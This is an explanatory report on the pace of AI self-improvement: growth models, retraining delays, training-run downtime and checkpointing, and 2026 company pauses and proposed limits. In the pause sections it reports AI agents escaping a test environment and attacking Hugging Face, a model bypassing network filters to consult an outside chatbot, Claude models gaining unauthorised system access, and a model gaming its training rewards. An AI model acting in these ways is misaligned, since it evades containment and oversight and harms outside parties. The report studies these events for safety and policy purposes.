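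Ord expects less extreme growth. He finds it very unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero, and quite plausible that each round would improve AI by a roughly constant percentage. Growth would then start out exponential, at a human pace. As AI took over more of the research, rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until it leveled off as AI approached some limit on capability. In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

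The two pictures make different assumptions about how much more a bigger workforce can do in one round. In the delayed growth equation, a workforce a thousand times larger finds far more improvements in the same three months, so the gain per round keeps rising. If extra AI researchers soon get in each other's way, as Trammell suspects they might, the gain per round may rise little or not at all, and Ord's exponential phase describes growth better.

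### How much would retraining slow things down?

The most obvious reason a round might take a long time is that a new model has to be trained. In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated the effect of this training in two ways and got quite different answers.

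His theoretical analysis starts from the number of times software efficiency must double before software research goes twice as fast. His median estimate is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole round to take half as long, training must also be twice as fast. A developer can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing power, in half the time, rather than a smarter model with the same computing power. So the pace of progress doubles after six doublings of software efficiency rather than five, and acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

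Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise have been very fast. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. Davidson also assumes that developers can keep dividing the training work among enough chips at once. If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow the process much more. Training runs would eventually have to become very short, since halving a 100-day run ten times leaves less than two and a half hours.

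His other approach was a pair of spreadsheet models. A developer has just trained a model that can do all AI research, in a run that took 100 days. Software would at first double in efficiency roughly once a month, about ten times the pace of early 2025. In one spreadsheet the developer never has to retrain, so every improvement takes effect at once. In the other it divides its computing power equally between research and continual retraining. Davidson calculated how long each would take to reach infinite capability. He also tried an initial run of 30 days:

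| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Months without retraining | Months with a 30-day initial run | Months with a 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take a little over three times as long if the initial run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days, both much larger slowdowns than 20%. The bottom row also assumes faster progress at the start, which is partly why its times are so short.

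Davidson's explanation is that the theoretical analysis assumes gradual automation. In that analysis, developers shorten their training runs as AI speeds up research, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheets, full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes as long as it did before. Retraining brings little benefit for the first two months, because adding 60 days of training to the 100 already done only raises the model's effective training to about 1.6 times its starting level.

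The spreadsheets probably overstate how much waiting by itself slows progress, because the developer that retrains also has only half as much computing power for research as the one that doesn't. That would slow it down even if training were instantaneous. The spreadsheets also set no minimum length for training, so, like the theoretical analysis, they allow growth to become infinite. Ord's theorem rules this out if every improvement has to wait for a training run of some minimum length.

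Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over the research. Such a fast explosion is much more plausible if developers have already cut their runs to a month or less. A company that suddenly automated its research might therefore have a slower start than one that had spent years shortening its training runs.

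### What can improve without retraining?

Developers can also improve an AI system without replacing its main model. They can write better prompts, give an agent better tools, redesign its harness, or fine-tune the existing weights with a little more post-training. They can also store the weights with less numerical precision, which lets the same chips run more copies. Some of these changes take effect almost at once. Forethought's study leaves them out of the retraining model, and Davidson accepts that they could allow a very fast takeoff if they turned out to be large.

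They are also an exception to the result on fixed delays. Li and colleagues assume that there is a delay before any improvement helps with research, and note that their proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous source of feedback.

Ord doubts that the fast changes could go on for long by themselves. In his example, an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own harness might take seconds per round and might well make some progress. But the harness is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside never changes. Other routes have much longer rounds. He estimates that designing better pretraining takes months, and that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades.

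Fast gains would still greatly increase growth even if they ran out before the next round. In the chip-factory example, each three-month round eventually doubled computing speed. Suppose a software company also doubles its efficiency with a new model every three months, and better prompts and tools double it again before the next model arrives. Its efficiency then grows fourfold per round, or 256-fold per year instead of 16-fold. Growth remains exponential because the fast gains stop until there is a new model to work with.

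Singular growth would require the quick changes to keep producing further quick changes indefinitely. Fine-tuning seems more likely to do this than harness design, since it alters the model itself. How far a developer can improve one model this way before needing a new one is an empirical question that Davidson's study does not address.

### What could an observer measure?

Ord thinks that even if self-improvement cannot lead to a singularity, a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

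An observer could not tell from a short record whether singular growth had begun, because that depends on all future rounds. For example, three rounds might have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the time per round keeps halving, infinitely many more rounds will finish within the next three months. If no round can take less than three months, only one more will finish in that time.

Accelerating growth isn't proof of an explosion either. Ord imagines that some measure of AI capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would not become infinite at any fixed date. Ord would still count a fast-rising growth rate as some evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how much shorter the rounds of improvement could get.

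Even telling steady growth from accelerating growth takes time. Li and colleagues studied an unrealistically favourable case, without any delay, in which an observer sees every improvement as it arrives. The observer also knows how often improvements arrived at first and exactly how much each would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. If improvements are small and frequent, the observer can recognise acceleration while most of the expected time to the singularity remains. But if each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs about eight of them to reach an error rate of 5%, according to their approximate formula. By the ninth, less than a tenth of the expected time is left.

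The measure of capability can also cause confusion. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that average becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, could similarly become infinite in principle while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

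Generation time is easier to interpret, and Ord suggests that requiring the leading developers to disclose theirs may be a good idea. He is most interested in the figures for pretraining and for one form of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If successive reports showed rounds getting shorter, regulators would have a warning that growth might accelerate. If the rounds stopped getting shorter, that would suggest a minimum, at least for the methods then in use.

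In Forethought's study, Davidson gave rough estimates, as of March 2025, of about three months for a leading model's training run and one to two years for the gap between such models. Neither figure is quite the generation time. The gap between releases depends partly on commercial decisions, and a company can use a new model in its own research before selling it.

The length of a training run is also an incomplete guide to how long a round of improvement takes. Suppose a company starts a three-month run every three months. An improvement to pretraining found halfway through one run has to wait six weeks for the next to begin and three months for it to finish, so it takes four and a half months to reach a working model, before any testing or human review. If the company had enough chips to start a new run every month, the average wait would fall to about two weeks, but training would still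 take three months. A disclosure would be useful to a regulator only if it covered the whole period from finding an improvement to using it in further research, and gave separate figures for improvements that need a new training run and those that don't.

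## How much time do failures and maintenance cost?

A training run that needs 90 days of computing takes longer than 90 days, because large runs keep stopping. In most of them, thousands of chips each process a share of the data. They must all combine their results before any can start the next step, so if one chip fails, the rest have to wait.

This makes a cluster far less reliable than its parts. If each part fails once every five years, one of 100,000 such parts will fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to exchange data, cites an estimate of this kind for the network links in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips most AI companies use for training.

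### Why training runs stop

The best-known record of these stops, now rather old, is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 stops, for firmware upgrades or changes to the settings and data. Of the 419 unexpected ones, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs. Software bugs caused 13%, and network switches and cables caused 8%. Automation handled nearly all of the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

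Hardware has since become more reliable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected stops a day per 1,000 servers, if each server held eight GPUs, as is common.

Some faults don't stop a run. A part may keep working but slow down, which slows all the others too because the chips work in lockstep. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network problems and competing background tasks can slow training by about 35% on average. Downtime figures don't include this slowdown because the run is still going. A chip may also produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical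 errors to just seven machines, but each investigation took from several hours to several days.

Developers also stop runs to improve them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 17% of the incidents in those jobs were deliberate restarts to change the code or data. Not all of these should count as losses, because successive code updates raised chip efficiency in two large runs to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level, and an update took about a minute to install.

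### How often should a run save its work?

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after a crash. In 1974, J. W. Young published a rule for the best interval between checkpoints, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006.

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let S be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T the interval between checkpoints, and F the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share S/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, T/2. This happens once every F, so the share of time lost is

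S/T + T/(2F)

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−S/T² + 1/(2F) = 0

T = √(2 · S · F)

At this interval the two losses are equal, and together they come to √(2S/F).

Suppose saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, roughly as often as in the Llama 3 run. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 5.3% of its time to saving and another 5.3% to repeated work, or about 10.5% in total.

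That does not include the time needed to find the fault and restart, which adds R/F if each restart takes R. With ten-minute restarts, the run would lose another 5.6%. The rule is also an approximation. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that it holds only when saving and restarting take much less time than the gap between failures.

Most of the 10.5% loss is avoidable. Chips can copy their state into nearby memory and resume training while the copy moves to permanent storage, so the run pauses only for the copy into memory. Saxena and colleagues say this pause typically lasts a few seconds. If it lasted one second, the best interval between saves in the example would be about two and a half minutes, and the loss would fall to 1.4%. Wan and colleagues saved after every training step, with an overhead of less than 0.9%.

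Frequent checkpoints help less against silent data corruption. If an error goes unnoticed for two hours, every checkpoint from those two hours may contain it. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, so that engineers can return to one saved before the error.

Once checkpoints are quick to save, restart time matters most, especially in large clusters. Doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. This doubles the loss from restarts but raises the loss from checkpointing by only 41%, because checkpointing loss grows with the square root of the failure rate.

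### What the largest clusters achieve

Several companies now report a higher share of useful time than Meta did for Llama 3. Wan and colleagues reached 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, partly by keeping a few tested machines ready to replace broken ones. Meta's 32,000-GPU job reached 95–97%.

Google trains its models on chips it designs, called TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of training time was productive for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained in several data centres at once, and 97% for Gemini 1.0, which it trained on a smaller scale. When a group of TPUs failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, the system continued without it. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. About half the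 lost time came from rare cases in which this automatic recovery failed.

A training run can lose a lot of time even when the typical restart is quick. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 21.9-day pretraining run with 103 recoveries and a median recovery time of 9.7 minutes. If every recovery had taken that long, together they would have taken about 17 hours. But only 77% of the run's time went into training that contributed to the final model, so the run lost about five days. The other four or so days must have gone to unusually slow recoveries, repeated training, and other operational interruptions.

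Small clusters can also lose time to failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 504 GPUs in which a program tried to restart training automatically after a failure. The program succeeded in only 4 of 12 cases, though median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people handled the restart.

The most pessimistic figure comes from Meta's attempt to use about 100,000 GPUs for one run. Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and measured restarts of up to ten minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten them. With ten-minute restarts, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would have been left for training. At that rate, a cluster three times as large as the 32,000-GPU one would have done less than one and a half times as much useful work. Reconnecting the GPUs, just one part of a restart, took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds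 with 98,000.

To address this, Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 continue. The restarted group copies the current state of the model from a healthy group and rejoins. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, a failure stopped the whole cluster for three minutes rather than ten, including the pause when the failed group rejoined. They calculate that this would raise useful time from 44% to 80%.

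Both percentages are based on one short test and an assumed failure rate. The assumed rate seems high. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, and assuming eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. The old method would then achieve about 80% and the new one about 93%. A larger cluster may well have other kinds of failure, so the actual rate could lie between the two.

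Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) takes the same idea further. Groups of chips train mostly independently and exchange updates in the background, and a central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for every group. In simulations, each chip failed once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips had a failure every 13 seconds. The cluster did useful work 18% of the time if every failure stopped all the chips, 40% if it could pause briefly and continue with fewer chips, and 86% if it was divided into 16 independent groups.

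Any method that lets groups get out of sync might produce a worse model. Google DeepMind found comparable quality in real training runs at much smaller scale. Salpekar and colleagues also found no lasting difference in tests with 256 GPUs, although they say it is questionable whether such results would hold at 100,000 GPUs.

Reinforcement learning is easier to protect in one respect, because much of the computing goes into having copies of the model attempt tasks, and one copy can fail without spoiling the others' attempts. One of Beam's reinforcement-learning runs lost about 7% of the groups of attempts in a batch when a fault shut down several racks of chips. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that restarts a failed copy and recovers the text it had already written, so the copy can resume partway through an attempt.

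### Cutting power at peak hours

Electricity grids also limit availability. In March 2026 Google announced agreements with five American utilities to reduce power use at some of its data centres when the grid is under most strain, according to Vozpópuli's *Google is signing new utility deals to curb data-center power use* (2026). The agreements cover up to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Google says in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that it can reduce power use by limiting machine-learning work or rescheduling it.

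The power cuts probably add up to only a few hours, though Google will not disclose the exact terms. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* cites a paper by Tyler Norris, who now works at Google. Norris calculated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand with little new capacity if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption. That equals a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year, and the average cut would last 1.7 hours. The grids could take on more customers if each accepted larger cuts.

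A planned cut also does less damage than a crash of the same length. Engineers can save a checkpoint first, so they lose no completed work, and they can schedule less urgent jobs for other hours. But they cannot just switch off a large run. Meta found that when tens of thousands of GPUs stopped or started together, power demand could change suddenly by tens of megawatts. It later introduced a system to smooth these changes, which added 45 seconds to the three-minute stoppage in the 98,000-GPU test.

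### Availability in the growth equation

These figures make it possible to estimate how much downtime slows self-improvement. If a company's computing power is available a fraction a of the time, it has a · C in the growth equation instead of C. Growth is then a^λ times as fast at every level of software efficiency, so reaching any given level takes 1/a^λ times as long.

This applies when a steady share of the chips is out of action while the rest keep running, which also reduces duplicated work. If everything stops at once, the stopped days produce nothing and the researchers duplicate each other as much as before when work resumes, so the process takes 1/a times as long.

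The table applies both formulas to some of the availabilities above, as an illustration, with λ set at 0.5:

| Availability | Where the figure comes from | Extra time if a share of chips is out | Extra time if everything stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | Norris's power cuts | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 97% | ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 1.5% | 3% |
| 93% | Gemini 2.5 | 4% | 8% |
| 90% | Llama 3, lower bound | 5% | 11% |
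| 80% | Meta's new method, about 100,000 GPUs | 12% | 25% |
| 77% | Beam | 14% | 30% |
| 44% | Meta's old method, about 100,000 GPUs | 51% | 127% |

Only the 44% loss in the last row would slow progress much, and Meta wrote its paper because it considered that loss unacceptable. For most companies, a year of progress would take weeks longer at most.

Even these percentages overstate the slowdown relative to a forecast based on past progress. Companies had downtime in the past too, so measured growth rates already include it. Downtime would slow progress relative to such a forecast only if availability fell. If it fell from 95% to 80% as clusters grew, progress would take 9% longer if downtime affected only a share of the chips at a time, or 19% longer if it stopped everything.

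A single training run is closer to the case where everything stops, because each step depends on the one before. A run that needs 90 days of computing takes 93 days at 97% availability and 113 days at 80%, and the extra days lengthen the whole round.

AI may also reduce downtime as self-improvement proceeds. Finding the cause of a fault is often the slowest part of fixing it, and AI can already help with that, as it did in the debugging incident at Anthropic. Replacing a broken chip is physical work, but a run can continue on spare machines in the meantime.

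### Using idle time

A system can do useful work when it isn't working on its main task. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) observes that a language model often has the relevant material, such as a company's code, before anyone asks a question about it. While it waits, the model can predict likely questions, reason through them and store the results as notes. It then needs less computing to answer the real question.

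*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that on reasoning tests, preparing before a question arrived cut the computing needed afterward to about a fifth, for the same accuracy. When several related questions shared the same preparation, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. Preparation works best when the questions are easy to predict.

An AI research agent waiting for a person's approval could use the time in a similar way, such as by preparing the next experiment for both a yes and a no. If a system worked on its main task 90% of the time and was half as productive in the remaining 10%, its effective availability would be 95%. But this requires chips that are switched on and otherwise idle, so it doesn't help during a power cut or hardware failure, and a company that already gives its idle chips to other jobs would gain less.

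## How much would ordered pauses slow self-improvement?

A company that orders a pause can choose what stops, when work resumes and what its staff do in the meantime, whereas a breakdown stops whatever depends on the broken part. OpenAI and Anthropic both ordered pauses in 2026 that stopped only some of their work.

### What the companies stopped

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the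 latest models it intended to release.

The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted it on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI had paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks because it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

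OpenAI soon had to stop again. On 20 September, an internal model used a gap in the network filters to consult an outside chatbot, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop had failed. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI still had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws.

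Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and software a model practises with during training. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some of the higher-risk environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring software.

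In April, Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This was the company's longest delay to training, and it was still in force in early December. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

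### Why some pauses cost more than others

Stopping internal use of AI can delay a lot of other work, because people rely on the models for it. If Anthropic's engineers really were four times as productive with Claude, as they reported, then in two weeks without any model they would do only as much as they usually do in three and a half days. They would lose much less if only the newest model were unavailable and they could go back to the previous one.

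Stopping a training run, by contrast, frees chips and people for other work. If they move to other capabilities research, the pause changes the order of the work more than the amount. If they move to safety, capabilities research slows down, but the company gets more safety research done. OpenAI gave safety projects priority when it moved paused work into more secure environments.

Some of that safety work may also save time later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to earn rewards by gaming its tasks. Fixing faulty environments in April may have prevented more such losses. But new safeguards can keep using computing power after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors.

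A company can also make up some of the delay after a pause. The computing time lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered, but new chips keep arriving, and if experiments continue, researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Suppose a 90-day training run starts six weeks late at a company whose computing power and software efficiency both triple every year. By then, the company has about 14% more of each. If the run can use all the extra chips, it takes 70 days instead of 90, so the model is only about three weeks late. If the experiments had stopped too, only the extra chips would help, and the model would be about a month late. The company would recover less if the missing model would have sped up the research.

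### Two weeks in every thirteen

Suppose a company has to pause for two weeks in every thirteen, or eight weeks a year, and doesn't make up the lost time afterwards. If everything stops during a pause, its availability is 11/13, or about 85%. Progress takes 13/11 times as long, so a year's worth takes about 61 weeks.

Now suppose that only the largest training runs stop, and that they use a tenth of the company's research computing, as final training runs did at OpenAI in 2024. With λ at 0.5, research continues at 95% of its normal speed during each pause if the freed chips stand idle. A year's progress then takes about three days longer. Even if the largest runs used half the computing, it would take less than three weeks longer. If the company uses the freed chips for experiments, the calculated loss is zero.

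But a large training run also produces the model that will work on the next round, which that calculation leaves out. With these pauses, a run that needs 90 days of computing takes about 106 days on average. If the run makes up half of a 180-day round, the round takes 9% longer. Experiments that continue during the pauses might improve the next model and offset part of this delay. So stopping only the largest runs would slow progress by between almost nothing and 9%, compared with 18% for stopping everything.

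Pauses on a fixed calendar would do little to slow very fast growth. In the earlier example, with an r of 3 and a first doubling that took 30 days, software efficiency became infinite on day 81. If the company works for eleven weeks before its first pause, software efficiency doubles more than six times in those weeks, and the pause delays infinite efficiency only until day 95.

A two-week pause after every doubling would be far more effective. Software would have doubled only twice by day 81. It could never double more than 26 times a year, which rules out singular growth whatever the value of r. Software could still improve 67-million-fold in a year, so a manageable pace would require longer pauses. With a three-month pause after each doubling, software could improve at most 16-fold a year.

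### A wait for every new model

Anthropic's 14-day wait similarly sets a minimum time between one model and the next that it can help build. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, the wait applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

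The rule probably slows Anthropic's research only a little for now, because the company can continue it with the previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, going 14 days without it would delay progress by a little over two days, and going 90 days without it would delay progress by 15.

The wait would matter more if rounds became very short. A company could fit in 26 rounds a year with a 14-day minimum, but only four to six with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes. In the growth equation with a fixed delay, if r is 1.386 and nothing else takes any time, the logarithm of software efficiency would double about once a month with a 14-day delay. With a 60- to 90-day delay, it would double every four to six months.

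But a company could avoid the wait by improving the tools around its old model, or by making many small updates that don't count as a new frontier model. Legislators would therefore need to define "new frontier model" carefully, as well as choose the number of days.

### What would a limit have to measure?

More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, read the letter as implicitly claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. A government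 that wanted to use the option would need to know how much of the research AI was doing and how fast capabilities were rising, and the companies hold most of that information.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers must slow how fast they improve capabilities, though this does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators working inside each company would confirm that they had. After that, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. The first step is difficult because there is no agreed measure of how safe is safe enough.

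A waiting period is easier to check. An inspector needs the date a model finished training and a record of what it has worked on since. But the company keeps that record, so the inspector also needs enough access to tell whether it is complete.

A monthly limit of the kind Ord mentions, set at 10%, would allow capability to roughly triple in a year, with growth no faster than exponential. It would not slow progress that stayed below the limit. But models improve in jumps. A company might show no gain for five months and then 40% in the sixth, which breaks the monthly limit but not an equivalent half-yearly one. The regulator would also need a scale on which 10% means the same thing for weak and strong models, and no existing benchmark clearly provides one. Testers would need access to unreleased models.

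Ord also mentions enforced pauses at set levels of capability. OpenAI's work on its model Astra shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has reached such a level. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level and tightened its controls on the model without waiting to be sure. Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of writing attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in its training data. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model against a real browser and operating system. OpenAI reported that it settled the question on 1 September, 25 days after raising it. A rule requiring proof first would have left the model under weaker controls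 all that time. OpenAI was also judging its own model, which an outside regulator might not accept.

In November, Amodei proposed that the law also include mandatory safety thresholds. Companies would have to meet them before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This would put the burden of proof on the company, because uncertainty would prolong the pause rather than prevent it.

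The least disruptive pauses may be the hardest to verify. If a company stopped all its computing, its data centres would use much less electricity, which outsiders could notice. If it stopped only its largest runs, the same chips might be used for experiments or customers' requests, and an inspector would have to find out what they were running.

### What if rivals keep going?

A pause at one company can delay the world's best model by no more than that company's lead, unless its rivals depend on copying its work. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next. A six-week pause would delay the best model by six weeks, but a six-month pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would overtake the leader halfway through.

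Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. During roughly the same period as the delay, Google released four frontier models in about a month, according to Freedom Bunker.

Competition had already weakened Anthropic's policy on pauses. In February 2026 the company rolled back a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It explained the change by pointing to the case of a developer that pauses alone to put safety measures in place while others carry on. In August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (The Next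 Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). By the end of that month it had disclosed its narrower pauses, and in November it delayed its next model. Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise, but it was free to decide when and for how long.

The pressure to drop a pause will probably grow as research gets faster. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that rate, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year ago. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would give up 20 weeks of progress at today's pace. Faster progress therefore makes short pauses more useful for safety, but the company that observes them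 also loses more.

Investors might add to the pressure, although they did not at first. Anthropic had recently gone public, and Parekh notes that its share price was up about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month pause.

If all American companies paused together, China would be the main concern. Suppose the American companies are nine months ahead and stop everything for two weeks in every thirteen, while Chinese companies keep going at the Americans' normal speed. The American lead would last almost five years. If the Americans instead worked at half speed all year round, it would last 18 months.

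Amodei hopes for a longer delay than this lead allows. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind and do not slow down, they would reach those capabilities before a two-year delay ended, and perhaps before a one-year delay did. A delay that long would require either an agreement with China or a longer American lead. Amodei wants to pursue both, by seeking cooperation on safety and keeping the export controls on advanced chips.

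Neither government welcomed the September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### Is slowing down worth the cost?

Delaying AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down, because he expects progress to seem fast anyway and thinks developers can now use the time well. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out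 cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly.

Fist and Khan are more hesitant. They think the evidence on how much automation is speeding up AI progress is unclear, and that shortages of computing power or data might hold progress back. But they cannot rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusually strong hacking skills. They therefore want the United States to prepare now, with policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. They think that with good preparation, AI might even advance faster and spread more widely than it does today. Preparation could also shorten a pause, since OpenAI spent much of its August pause building isolation and monitoring that it could have built beforehand.

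Others object to giving anyone the power to slow AI down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules in their own favour, since they can afford the most lawyers. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would check whether companies follow the rules, which addresses neither complaint.

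Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow down. He suggested that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might reduce misuse, but it would not slow self-improvement if the companies kept using the models in their own research. It could even speed up self-improvement if chips that would have served customers went to research.

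Some critics think slowing down is not enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks of much more powerful systems acceptable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is partly about whether a year or two of safety research would solve most of the problem. If not, a temporary slowdown would not be enough, because the same dangers would return when it ended.

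## What is lost when a system's internal state is wiped?

A paused system can usually resume where it stopped, but a system that has been reset may have to relearn some things unless that knowledge exists elsewhere.

### Where the knowledge is stored

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by the layer they change: the context, the memory and stored skills, the weights, or the surrounding code. A reset can erase any of these layers but rarely erases all of them.

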